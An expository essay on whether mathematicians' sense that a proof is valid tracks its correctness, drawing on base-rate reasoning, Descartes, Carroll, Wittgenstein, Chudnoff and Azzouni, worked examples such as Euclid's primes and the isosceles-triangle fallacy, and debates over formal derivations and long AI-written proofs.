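# Whether the sense that a proof is valid tracks its correctness in long and machine-generated proofs

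## Proof, validity and what it means for a feeling to track them

A mathematical proof is an argument meant to show that a statement must be true, given definitions and results that mathematicians already accept. For example, a very short proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses the same example and notes that trying a few pairs only illustrates the pattern. The proof covers every pair. Most people who follow it feel that the conclusion has to be true.

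The sense of validity is a reader's feeling, before any formal check, that a step or a whole argument must be right. Mathematicians accept most proofs based on this feeling. It is evidence of correctness only if it arises more often for correct proofs than for incorrect ones, and saying how much more often requires a careful definition of a correct proof.

### Informal proofs and formal derivations

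The proofs in journals and textbooks mix ordinary language with symbols and leave many steps to the reader. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, follow the usual convention and call these proofs informal, though they need not be careless. The argument about even numbers is informal because it does not mention the rule that turns 2a + 2b into 2(a + b), or the fact that a + b is a whole number. A reader supplies both without noticing. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) uses a working definition in which a written proof is complete to a mathematician who knows how to prove its steps using the text and standard knowledge. Completeness therefore depends partly on the reader, and a student may get stuck at a line that a specialist passes over.

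A formal derivation, often called a formal proof, is a finite list of statements in a formal language. Every line must either be an axiom or assumption, or follow from earlier lines by a stated rule. No step depends on anyone's understanding of the subject, so a computer can check the whole derivation. Programs that do this are called proof assistants. The most common one in recent work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013.

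Formal proofs spell out far more detail than informal ones. DeDeo and Duede compare the informal proof of a recent theorem, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, with its version in Lean. The informal proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, such as theorems and lemmas. The Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations, each a definition or a statement with its proof. A reader convinced by the informal proof has therefore gone through far fewer explicit items than the Lean version contains.

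### Valid steps, correct proofs and gaps

An inference is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, so that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example of someone who reasons that high university fees mean only the rich will enrol, that the university charges high fees, and that therefore only the rich will enrol. This inference is valid, but its conclusion may be false because the first premise may be false. In a proof, the premises are axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, so if those hold and every step is valid, the theorem holds. A counterexample, such as another argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion, shows that an inference is invalid.

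A proof is correct if its steps establish the stated theorem, so even a true theorem can have an incorrect proof. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 36/64 into 3/4.

DeDeo and Duede give a more tempting case, a faulty proof that there is no largest prime number. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is a prime larger than N, which is a contradiction. The theorem is true, but we cannot conclude that M is prime just because no number from 2 to N divides it. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is not divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5 but equals 11 times 11. Euclid's argument needs only the weaker claim that M has some prime factor, which must then be larger than N. Mathematicians have derived the theorem in Lean and the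 other major formal languages, but as DeDeo and Duede point out, those derivations do not justify this particular argument.

A generous reader could still try to save the step. If N were the largest prime, no prime smaller than M would divide M, and a number above 1 that no smaller prime divides is itself prime. So "M is prime" does follow from the assumption, once someone adds a fact that the text leaves out. On this reading the proof has a gap, meaning that the justification for a necessary step is missing. Some gaps are easy to fill and some cannot be filled at all, and a reader often cannot tell which kind a gap is from the text alone. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* allows for both kinds in its account of gaps, in which what the author has established so far, together with the results the author relies on, fails to support the next claim, either because a further result is needed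 or because the claim is false.

The same work borrows two terms from the theory of argument. To rebut an argument is to show that its conclusion is false, and to undercut it is to show that the reasoning does not support the conclusion. A critic can undercut a proof without rebutting it, as with the cancelled sixes. In mathematics, rebutting a proof always undercuts it too, because if the theorem is false then some step must have failed. A reader who finds a counterexample to the theorem therefore knows that the proof is wrong, but not where. A reader who is sure of the theorem on other grounds still does not know whether the proof is valid.

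Philosophers disagree about what makes an informal proof correct. On the standard view, it is correct if it corresponds to a formal derivation. Good published proofs also contain small local mistakes, so few would count as correct under a definition that demanded perfection. To count readers' errors, researchers usually have to rely on the judgement of experts who have examined the text closely, or on an error that an experimenter planted.

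### Tracking as a matter of two rates

In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush describes an account of knowledge that rests on two conditional probabilities. The probability that a person believes a claim if it is true must be high, and so must the probability that the person does not believe it if it is false. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth.

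Carrying this over to proofs takes one adjustment. A true theorem could not have been false, so it makes little sense to ask how likely a reader would be to believe it in that event. But there are plenty of correct proofs and plenty of incorrect ones, and a reader can be shown some of each. The two rates are then:

- how often the reader has the sense of validity when the proof is correct;
- how often the reader has it when the proof is incorrect.

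The sense of validity tracks correctness to the degree that a reader finds correct proofs compelling more often than incorrect ones. If a reader finds 90% of both compelling, the feeling carries no information about correctness, however strong it is. The ratio of the two rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is a natural measure of how strongly the feeling supports the verdict "correct", and Barnes (2006) describes it this way in comments on Roush's earlier book, *Tracking Truth*.

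In practice, experimenters record readers' verdicts, not their feelings. The second rate then becomes the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect proofs that a reader judges correct. Verdicts are an imperfect stand-in for feelings, since a reader may accept a proof because a famous colleague wrote it, or reject one that feels right because they suspect the experiment is a trick.

A person can be right most of the time without tracking the truth. Roush discusses a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective. Jones tests each widget with a detector that errs three times in a thousand. Smith approves every widget without testing it, so his error rate is only one in a thousand. Over a million widgets, though, Smith passes all 1,000 defective ones, while Jones passes about three and wrongly rejects about 2,997 good ones. Smith's approval doesn't depend on whether the widget is defective.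 Similarly, a mathematician who believes every theorem in a good journal without reading the proofs has an excellent record, but those beliefs don't track whether the proofs are correct.

### The same reader with two different piles of proofs

A reader usually wants to know how likely a proof is to be correct given that it seems correct. This depends on the two rates and on the base rate, the share of correct proofs among those the reader is shown.

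Suppose a reader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones, and sees 100 proofs.

| Correct proofs in the pile | Correct proofs the reader accepts | Incorrect proofs the reader accepts | Probability that an accepted proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 6 | 72/78 = 0.92 |
| 20 | 18 | 24 | 18/42 = 0.43 |

The reader is equally skilled in both rows, and only the pile has changed. In general, if a is the rate of acceptance for correct proofs, f the false acceptance rate and b the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

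P(correct, given acceptance) = ab / (ab + f(1 − b)).

If a reader feels that 90% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones are valid, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so a feeling of validity triples the odds that a proof is correct. Odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. When fewer than a quarter of the proofs are correct, most of the ones this reader accepts are wrong.

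Recognising correct proofs more reliably would barely raise the figure for the poor pile. A reader who accepted every correct proof, and still 30% of the incorrect ones, would only raise it from 0.43 to 0.45. To get back to 0.92, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 30% to just under 2%. So for anyone reading proofs from a doubtful source, the false acceptance rate matters far more than the rate of accepting correct proofs.

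Real base rates can differ this much. In the *First Proof* project, mathematicians referee AI systems' attempts at research problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a test set of 16 proofs from the project's second round, of which 3 were correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third round the five systems solved nine, seven, four, three and none of the ten problems. When the reader in the example accepts a proof from a source that is right nine times in ten, the probability that the proof is correct is 0.96. If the source is never right, then even if the text is convincing, the probability is zero.

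The calculation assumes that the reader's two rates stay the same when the pile changes. But a false acceptance rate depends on both the reader and the kind of incorrect proof. Someone who catches 70% of the slips in student homework may catch far fewer in a polished manuscript by an expert or a machine. If a new source has both a lower base rate and more persuasive errors, 0.43 is too optimistic.

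### Cause, reliability and justification

Asking whether the sense of validity can be trusted may mean asking whether a proof's correctness causes the feeling, whether the feeling is reliable, or whether it justifies belief. These questions are pressing because readers may now have to judge long AI-written proofs. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports on a 1,147-page proof that the five experts who assessed it said they "do not claim to fully understand". Readers also have little experience of how often AI-written proofs are correct, or of how persuasive the incorrect ones are.

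The causal question is what produces the reader's feeling that a proof is valid. In the good case, the feeling comes from understanding why a step follows. In other cases, it may come from clean notation and a confident style. Knowing the cause does not settle whether the feeling is reliable. If careful mathematicians also tend to write well, a reader who responds only to good writing will accept correct proofs more often than incorrect ones, until someone writes well without being careful about the mathematics. Equally, real understanding may cause the feeling whenever a proof is correct, while something else causes an identical feeling when it is incorrect.

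Reliability, in the sense that matters for evidence, depends on the two rates, which experiments can measure without settling the causal question. Defenders of the standard view can accept this too. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who holds that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that a formal derivation exists. Whatever psychological processes a mathematician uses, Avigad writes, "they are reliable insofar as they track the correspondence".

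Justification is harder, because philosophers disagree about what it requires. Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. A mathematician's policy of believing everything in a good journal passes that test but fails Roush's stricter account of good evidence. Another question is whether an argument can justify belief and later turn out to be wrong. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022) uses Silvia De Toffoli's term "simil-proof" for a shareable argument that some people have accepted as a proof after checking its parts. Simil-proofs are all that readers ever have, and some are not proofs. If checking one with proper care is enough for justification, as some philosophers hold, then a mathematician can be justified in believing a theorem on the basis of an argument that fails.

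These views differ less when the base rate is low and the reader knows it. In the earlier pile, where one proof in five is correct, accepting whatever seems right produces more false beliefs than true ones, so process reliabilism does not count those beliefs as justified. On a tracking account, the feeling is still evidence with the same likelihood ratio of three, and it raises the probability that the proof is correct from 0.20 to 0.43. That is a good reason to check the proof again, but not enough reason to believe it is correct.

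## Philosophical explanations of why a proof compels belief

Readers who follow a proof often feel they have no choice but to accept its conclusion. In *Inference and Compulsion*, Cozzo asks how an inference, roughly a piece of reasoning that does not divide into smaller ones, can be compelling. Philosophers have given very different answers. For judging whether the feeling tracks correctness, a good answer would also explain why some incorrect proofs feel just as compelling and help predict which ones do. Two short arguments, one correct and one incorrect, make the answers easier to compare.

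### A correct proof and a compelling fallacy

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts from any finite list of primes. Let Q be one more than their product. Like every whole number above 1, Q has at least one prime factor, p. If p were on the list, it would divide both Q and the product, so it would also divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is not on the list. Therefore, no finite list contains every prime. For example, if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, Q is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list.

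The fallacy "proves" that every triangle is isosceles. Wilson (2008), in *Lewis Carroll in Numberland*, includes it among the topics in the mathematical life of Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll. Take any triangle ABC. Draw the line that bisects the angle at A, and the line that crosses BC at right angles through its midpoint. If these lines coincide or are parallel, then AB = AC and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise they meet at a point O. From O, draw perpendiculars to the sides AB and AC, meeting them at E and F. Then:

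1. The triangles AEO and AFO have equal angles at A, a right angle each, and the side AO in common. They are therefore congruent, so AE = AF and OE = OF.
2. O is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so OB = OC.
3. The right-angled triangles OEB and OFC have equal hypotenuses and another pair of equal sides. They are therefore congruent, so EB = FC.
4. Adding the pieces, AB = AE + EB = AF + FC = AC.

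The first three steps are correct, and only the addition fails. Suppose AB is 8 and AC is 6. Then AE and AF are both 7, and EB and FC are both 1. E lies between A and B, so AB is 7 + 1. But F lies beyond C on the extension of AC, so AC is 7 − 1. Freehand sketches usually hide this by placing O inside the triangle, with E and F on the sides. O is always outside when AB and AC are unequal. A reader who notices this can still redraw the figure with both E and F on extensions, subtract twice, and get AB = AC again.

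The false proof that all triangles are isosceles compels readers to accept each step, but nobody believes its conclusion. Readers know that something is wrong but often cannot find the error.

### Seeing at once and running through a chain

René Descartes gave an early and detailed answer in his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. *Descartes' Method*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his definition of a method as reliable, easy rules that would keep anyone who followed them exactly from ever taking a falsehood for a truth. His method relies on two mental operations, intuition and deduction. Intuition is an attentive mind's conception of something, one "so easy and distinct as to leave no room for doubt". Deduction is inferring what follows necessarily from other things known for certain.

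Descartes holds that each step of a deduction needs its own intuition. To deduce that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1, a person has to see that 2 + 2 makes 4, that 3 + 1 makes 4, and that the claim follows from these two facts. Deduction differs from intuition in longer chains, where nobody can see all the links together. By the last link, a reader only remembers having seen the first ones, so part of the certainty comes from memory. In Rule 7, Descartes recommends going through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until the reader hardly relies on memory and seems to see the whole argument at once.

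This is a fairly good description of learning Euclid's proof. On a first reading, the reader has to remember why p divides the product while working out that p also divides Q. After a few readings, most of the proof becomes one thought, that dividing Q by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The reader still has to remember, or prove separately, that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor.

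Running through the isosceles fallacy repeatedly also makes the congruent triangles easier to see and the conclusion seem to follow more smoothly. Repetition protects against forgetting a step, but this argument has only four steps, and its fault has nothing to do with memory. Repetition may even do harm if a reader mistakes growing familiarity for insight.

In Rule 2, Descartes claims that people never go wrong in the deduction itself, and that their errors come from relying on poorly understood experiences or from judging rashly. He also contrasts intuition with the judgement of an imagination that puts things together badly. He could therefore reply that the reader never had an intuition that F lies between A and C, but took it from a sketch. This diagnoses the fallacy correctly, but the reader can only apply it afterwards. While they were reading, accepting the position of F felt like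 part of seeing the argument. If "intuition" refers only to cases where the mind gets things right, readers need some way to tell an intuition from a convincing imitation, and the clarity of the experience does not provide one. Descartes's account does predict that confidence becomes riskier as chains of deduction become too long to hold in memory.

### Why another premise does not help

Descartes thought that readers would still have to rely on seeing even if every rule they used were written down. According to Gaukroger, in *Descartes's Conception of Inference*, Descartes's most vigorous complaint against the syllogism, the standard form of argument in the logic of his day, was that it gets in the way of reasoning. The same chapter quotes Rule 4, where Descartes denies that a method can teach people how to perform intuition and deduction, because anyone who could not already perform them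 would be unable to follow the method's rules either.

Lewis Carroll made a related point as a joke in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, a dialogue that the journal *Mind* published in 1895. Carroll takes a small argument from geometry:

- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal some third length.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

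The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When he protests that the Tortoise now has no choice, it offers to add that to the list too, as E. Months later Achilles is still adding statements to his nearly full notebook.

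Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" drew no published response in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017), but it is now a classic text in the philosophy of logic. It is usually taken to show that a rule of inference does a different job from a premise. Elijah Chudnoff, in *Inferential Seemings*, puts this in terms of what guides a reader. If appreciating that A and B support Z meant adding that claim as a further premise, C, then the reader would also need to appreciate that A, B and C support Z, and so on without end. The same regress arises even if the appreciation is not a premise, provided that moving from it to the conclusion takes a further act of appreciation.

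Like Carroll's Tortoise, a reader of Euclid could accept that p divides both Q and the product, and that a number dividing two others divides their difference, yet still not accept that p divides 1. No extra line in the text would help such a reader. Extra lines do help with the isosceles fallacy, because the text omits a false premise, that F lies between A and C. So spelling out an argument can expose a missing premise, but it can't give readers the ability to draw a conclusion from premises they accept. Carroll leaves open where that ability comes from. His regress also arises for good and bad arguments alike, so it gives no way to predict when the feeling of compulsion will mislead.

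### Compulsion as acceptance of a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein suspected that it was a mistake to look for a hidden force behind the steps of a proof. In the posthumously published *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he discusses a person who reaches the end of a proof and says they have to accept the conclusion. He takes this to express the person's unconditional acceptance, and doubts that it reports something further that made them accept it. In his view, to agree that one statement follows from another is to adopt a rule, and the "must" is part of that rule. He grants that laws of inference compel people, but in the way that other laws of a society do. Someone who infers differently comes into conflict with other people and with practical consequences, and if they depart far enough from the usual practice, others will no longer call what they do inferring.

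Berts (2016) develops a similar idea in *The Certainty of Mathematics*. He describes mathematical knowledge as involving a skill in working with concepts and symbols, and argues that mathematics is certain in the sense that its results are like rules.

Accepting Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes includes deciding in advance that no finite list of primes will count as complete. If someone claimed to have a complete list, mathematicians would assume a mistake rather than examine it with an open mind. They could find a missing prime by multiplying the entries, adding one, and factoring the result.

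Readers of the isosceles fallacy refuse to adopt the rule because the new conclusion would conflict with ordinary measurement and with their earlier acceptance that a triangle can have sides of 6, 7 and 8. So they withdraw their acceptance of the proof and look for a bad step. Wittgenstein does not put it as a prediction, but this suggests that readers should find errors more easily when the conclusion clashes with something they already accept. They should miss more errors in the faulty proof that there is no largest prime, because its conclusion is true and conflicts with nothing they accept. The same should hold for a new theorem in a field with few earlier results.

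Critics worry that this account makes it too hard for a whole community to be wrong. Michael Dummett read Wittgenstein as holding that people are free to accept or reject a proof at each step, whatever they had agreed earlier. Other readers, including Barry Stroud, have argued for a weaker reading, in which the way we follow rules depends on contingent facts about human beings but is not open to choice. On the weaker reading, a community can break its own rules without noticing, as many generations of students have in step 4. But no one has a reason to look for an error until it causes a conflict somewhere, and the account gives no indication of how soon that will happen.

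### Seeing how a conclusion follows

Chudnoff takes the experience itself more seriously than Wittgenstein did. In *Intuition* (2013), he compares intuition to perception. Someone who sees a cup on the table has the impression that a cup is there and also seems to be aware of the cup itself. Similarly, Chudnoff argues, someone who intuits that a mathematical claim is true also seems to be aware of what makes it true.

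*Inferential Seemings* gives the example that there are as many ways to select 3 numbers from the first 10 as to select 7 (120 in each case). If one notices that choosing 3 numbers to take is the same as choosing 7 to leave behind, the claim itself seems true, and it is clear why. One can also derive the claim from a general formula for counting selections. A reader may then see that it follows from the formula, yet the claim on its own may seem no more obvious than before.

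Chudnoff calls the experience of seeing how a conclusion follows from premises an inferential seeming. He contrasts a reader who sees how the last line of a textbook argument follows with one who finds the step obscure but accepts it to keep up. The second reader takes out what he calls an "additional epistemic loan", perhaps by trusting the author, whereas the first reader's belief rests on the premises alone. Seeing how a conclusion follows gives a person some justification for thinking that it does. It need not make the conclusion seem true in its own right, and it need not lead to belief, since a reader may be interrupted or doubt their own judgement.

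Several existing theories cannot easily explain this combination. If seeing how a conclusion follows is just representing to oneself that it follows, it is unclear how the reader reaches the conclusion without using "it follows" as another premise, as Achilles did. If it is instead believing the conclusion because one must, given what one already accepts, then nobody could see how a conclusion follows and fail to believe it. Chudnoff proposes that the experience is an intuition that the premises support the conclusion and that, in the right circumstances, this intuition also works as an instruction to draw the conclusion. He compares it to a visitor's remark, "I am freezing", made to get the host to turn down the air conditioning, which states a fact and also makes a request. The regress never starts because the instruction is to infer the conclusion from the premises alone, without adding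 a statement about support.

Chudnoff himself points out a weakness in the comparison. A host may infer the request from the remark, or may rely on a convention about such remarks. But if a reader had to infer the instruction from the intuition, the regress would return, and there are no conventions between a person and their own intuitions. So the analogy does not quite explain the felt compulsion, which is the part that most needs explaining.

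Chudnoff's account fits the isosceles fallacy better than one might expect, because it allows readers to see, or seem to see, how the conclusion follows without believing it. Chudnoff also accepts that inferential seemings can be faulty. In a faulty case, the reader's belief would rest on premises that don't support it, so it would not be justified. In Euclid's proof, the reader seems to be aware of what makes the claim true, the leftover 1, and really is. In the fallacy, the reader seems to be aware of two sides made up of matching pieces, but one side isn't made up that way. Nothing in the account implies that these experiences feel different. The account can separate the steps a reader sees from those they take on trust, which would be worth knowing about someone who has just accepted a long proof, but it does not predict which of the steps they see are wrong.

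### Inference packages

Mathematicians wrote proofs for more than two thousand years before anyone had a formal logic strong enough to represent them, and most still write without consulting one. Yet specialists can usually turn accepted proofs into formal derivations. Jody Azzouni's *Why do informal proofs conform to formal norms?* (2009) treats it as a puzzle that mathematicians so often meet a formal standard they rarely consult. He does not question the standard itself, and writes that mathematicians would reject an informal proof if it became clear that no formal argument could reproduce its steps.

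Azzouni once held that an informal proof indicates a formal derivation. This is close to the view that a proof convinces readers because they somehow detect the derivation behind the text. In *Does Reason Evolve?*, Azzouni (2017) recalls realising in 2005 that none of his ways of connecting proofs to derivations was likely to make derivations accessible enough to mathematicians to explain what they do. Readers can't be convinced by a derivation they have no access to. He kept derivations as a standard for proofs and looked elsewhere for the cause of conviction.

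Azzouni's replacement is the inference package, which he describes as a psychological bundle that lets a person explore the effect of several assumptions at once without recognising what they are. He holds that a proof's correspondence with a derivation ultimately justifies its success, but that most of the certainty mathematicians feel comes from the packages they use to follow it.

Chudnoff's counting example shows what such a bundle might contain. A person who pictures ten numbers, three taken and seven left behind, sees immediately that there are as many ways to select seven as to select three. A formal derivation would have to establish that each number is either taken or left and never both, that swapping the two groups turns every selection of three into a selection of seven, that different selections stay different after the swap, that every selection of seven arises this way, and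 that collections whose members pair off exactly have the same size. The picture conveys the combined effect of these facts, and most people who find it convincing could not list them and do not need to.

In "The Compulsion to Believe", an essay in ProtoSociology's *Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008), Azzouni argues that the sense of validity comes from these ingrained packages, which mathematicians often use opportunistically, and that derivations are norms people impose on their reasoning afterwards. He rejects the suggestion that readers recognise validity through meaning, either by seeing that no interpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, or by insight into the objects the proof is about.

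An example elsewhere in the same volume gives his view some support. Mark Colyvan offers a five-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose accepted proof by Andrew Wiles runs to over a hundred pages. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In naive set theory, R both is and is not a member of itself. Since R is a member of itself, either R is a member of itself or Fermat's Last Theorem is true. But R is not a member of itself, so the theorem is true. Each step is valid in standard logic, and the whole argument is easy to take in, yet nobody feels forced to accept the theorem because of it. Being able to follow a short, formally valid argument is evidently not enough to compel belief. The example is not decisive, because readers also know that naive set theory is inconsistent, which gives them a good reason to withhold belief.

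Azzouni also doubts that reading a proof is one kind of experience, and in *Does Reason Evolve?* he calls it "strikingly heterogeneous". Readers get through some steps by manipulating symbols by memorised rules, without feeling that one statement implies another. They accept other steps because the author is probably right. Even when they see how the whole proof goes, they may understand it only piecemeal. If so, Descartes and Chudnoff have described only the best moments of reading a proof, and a reader's overall confidence is a mixture of insight, habit and trust. Azzouni bases this on his knowledge of mathematical practice and does not report how common each kind of step is.

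### Where a package can mislead

Packages explain the fit with formal norms if the assumptions built into them usually hold for the topic at hand. A specialist can then produce a derivation by making those assumptions explicit. Training and criticism probably do much to keep packages reliable. Early in the nineteenth century, for instance, many mathematicians pictured a continuous curve as smooth except at isolated corners, and reasoned accordingly. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function whose graph has no tangent at any point, and later generations learned not to trust that picture without a further assumption.

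Someone following Euclid's proof might picture the multiples of p marked at regular intervals along the number line. The product of the list is a marked point, and Q is the next number along. Since p is at least 2, Q can't also be marked. The picture includes several assumptions about whole numbers, such as that there is none between 0 and 1, and all of them are true. The reader is therefore right to be convinced, even if they could not state all of these assumptions.

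In the isosceles fallacy, the reader adds lengths along a line using a package that assumes the points come in the order shown in the sketch. This is normally harmless, since most textbook figures get the order right, and readers make the assumption without noticing. Azzouni argues in *Does Reason Evolve?* that reading diagrams depends heavily on convention, since a visible dot does not really look like a point with no size. But he adds that people can apply conventions involuntarily, as they do when they see a printed shape as a meaningful word. Rechecking the stated reasons doesn't help, because the false assumption is not among them. A formal version would expose it. David Hilbert's 1899 axioms for geometry include explicit rules about which points lie between which others, and under those rules step 4 requires a proof that F lies between A and C.

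Diagrams can still be reliable for some purposes. Kenneth Manders, whose work Azzouni cites, has argued that Euclid's practice allowed geometers to take some information from a figure, such as whether a point is inside a triangle, because small drawing errors do not usually affect it. They could not take exact equalities from the figure. The isosceles fallacy relies on the permitted kind of information but gets it wrong, because the sketch shows an arrangement that the construction can never produce. A geometer following the practice properly would have to draw the figure more carefully or consider the other possible arrangements.

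Of the accounts considered here, Azzouni's gives the most specific prediction about where compulsion will mislead. It predicts that readers will go wrong at steps where they apply a familiar package to a case in which one of its hidden assumptions fails. These steps should seem ordinary, and rereading should expose them less often than it exposes a misquoted theorem or a slip in algebra, which break rules that readers can state. If this is right, a reader's false acceptance rate depends on the kind of error. It will be low for errors that violate an explicit rule, but for errors that violate only a hidden assumption, it will be close to the rate at which the reader accepts correct proofs.

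The prediction is hard to apply before an error comes to light. Readers by definition do not know what their packages assume, and philosophers who identify a package only after it has failed can explain any mistake this way. A fair test would start from a package whose assumptions someone has already written out, such as the one for adding lengths. Experimenters could then give readers pairs of similar-looking arguments, one where an assumption holds and one where it fails, and compare how often readers accept each.

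## What makes an informal proof correct

Even a complete explanation of why proofs compel belief would not settle what makes a proof correct. Azzouni and many other philosophers and mathematicians take formal derivations as the standard of correctness, while others think this misdescribes proofs. The disagreement affects how researchers count readers' errors, because the same argument can be correct on one account and defective on another.

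### Strict and loose versions of the standard view

Saunders Mac Lane gave a well-known statement of the standard view in 1986. He wrote that a proof, in practice, is a sketch with enough detail "to make possible a routine translation of this sketch into a formal proof". Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, quotes and criticises both this statement and Mac Lane's claim that the test of a proof should be formal and make no reference to its subject matter.

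Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, defends the view that a proof is rigorous exactly when it has a routine translation into a formal proof. A routine translation may still be difficult, or even infeasible, for a person to carry out. Hamami compares it to compiling a computer program, where software turns a programmer's compact instructions into a long sequence of elementary ones. On this model, trained readers have procedures for repeatedly expanding a line of a proof into smaller steps until only basic rules remain.

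Avigad holds a looser version: if a proof is correct, someone can turn it into a derivation with enough work. Weatherall and Wolfson report that he counts filling gaps and correcting errors as part of that work, so formalising a proof may involve more than spelling out what it already contains.

The strict version makes it fairly clear which derivations belong to which proof, but it may disqualify the many good published proofs that contain small mistakes. The loose version allows for those proofs but needs some limit on repair, because with enough repair an expert could turn almost any bad argument for a true theorem into a good one by replacing it. Where repair ends and a new proof begins is a matter of judgement, so on the loose version the correctness of some proofs is too.

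### Indicating a derivation

In 2004 Azzouni proposed the derivation-indicator view. On this view, an informal proof indicates to suitably trained readers that a derivation exists, and it succeeds as a proof if there is one. The informal proof is not itself an abbreviated derivation.

Azzouni wanted to explain why mathematicians agree so much. According to Tatton-Brown's *Rigour and Proof* (2020), a mathematician who thinks a proof is valid can generally convince others or else comes to see a flaw in it. If a proof's validity depends on whether a derivation exists, experts who disagree at least have a definite fact to converge on.

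Azzouni gave up the view because readers have no access to these derivations, almost none of which anyone has written down. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, quotes Azzouni's admission that he kept falling "against my will" into supposing that readers unconsciously respond to them. Tatton-Brown thinks some published criticisms of the view appear valid, and offers a simpler explanation of the agreement.

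### Objections to the standard view

The problem with unwritten derivations also gives reason to doubt the standard view in general. Yehuda Rav's 1999 paper on why mathematicians prove theorems started much of the recent debate. Rav argued that readers follow a proof by understanding what it is about, and that formalising it removes its connection to the groups or spaces it describes, leaving only symbols and rules for manipulating them. *Informal Proofs and Mathematical Rigour* (Antonutti Marfori, 2010) argues that the standard view gives an implausible account of mathematical knowledge and does not explain why mathematical practice succeeds.

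Defenders can reply that people can meet a standard without consulting it. A carpenter who judges by eye that a shelf is level is right or wrong whether or not anyone checks it with a spirit level. Avigad adds that people who formalise accepted theorems often find small errors and omissions, but hardly ever doubt that a formal version is possible. This is a good reply about what correctness is, but it does not solve Azzouni's puzzle of why mathematicians so often meet a standard they rarely consult.

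Another objection is that an informal proof corresponds to too many derivations. Tanswell (2012), in *Proof and Prejudice*, works through the formalisation of a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. They cannot, because every domino covers one square of each colour, but the removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Most people find this convincing at once. Someone who formalises it has to decide whether a board is, for example, a set of pairs of numbers or a network of neighbouring squares, and whether colour is part of the board or calculated from a square's position. Different decisions lead to different derivations, and nothing in the informal proof favours one of them.

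In a 2015 paper, Tanswell objected to Azzouni's suggestion that a proof indicates a derivation, on the grounds that one proof can correspond to many derivations. Avigad thinks having many derivations helps, because the reader only has to be right that at least one exists, much as a hiker can be more confident of crossing a ravine if several paths lead through it. That seems to answer the objection for Avigad's version of the view, but it does less for the view that a derivation reveals the logical structure the proof had all along, since two derivations may reveal different structures. Tanswell concludes in *Proof and Prejudice* that formalisation may always be possible in principle, but that a proof can be rigorous without being formal underneath.

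Larvor objects that informal inference depends on content, whereas the validity of a step in a derivation depends only on its form. For example, the trick in Euclid's proof about primes, multiplying and then adding one, works for whole numbers but not for continuous quantities such as lengths. Larvor also points out that some steps in proofs are actions on things other than sentences, such as redrawing a diagram or sliding one knot past another along a string.

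Larvor's 2022 paper gives the example of a proof that, for any two potatoes, you can draw a closed loop on each skin so that the two loops have the same size and shape. The reader imagines pushing one potato partway into the other, as if they could overlap. The curve where the skins cross lies on both, so it can be drawn on each. Larvor holds that a reader who follows this proof is manipulating imagined potatoes, and that a derivation would replace that reasoning with something else.

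The usual reply is that formalisers can move the content into the premises by stating the relevant facts about numbers or surfaces as axioms, definitions and lemmas, so that every step is valid by form alone. A formal version of the potato proof would have to exclude cases where the skins merely touch at a point, and a careful geometer would want that too. Larvor expects this reply and concedes that the two sides tend to beg the question against each other, with one insisting that the informal proof itself proves the theorem and the other that it does so only by specifying a derivation. His objection is strongest as a claim about what readers do and weaker as a claim about correctness, because nobody has produced an accepted proof that cannot be formalised.

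### How informal writing can be reliable

Avigad defends the standard view but thinks its critics have noticed a real problem. It is hard to see how reading an informal proof can be good evidence that a derivation exists. A single wrong step ruins a derivation. If a reader had a 1% chance of misjudging each step, independently of the others, the chance of judging all of a hundred steps correctly would be about 37%, and derivations are often far longer than that. An informal proof contains even less information than a derivation does.

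Part of Avigad's answer is that informal proofs are less fragile. A skilled reader can see past a misprint or a slightly misstated lemma to what the author should have written. The rest of his answer is a set of strategies that mathematicians use to make serious errors easier to find.

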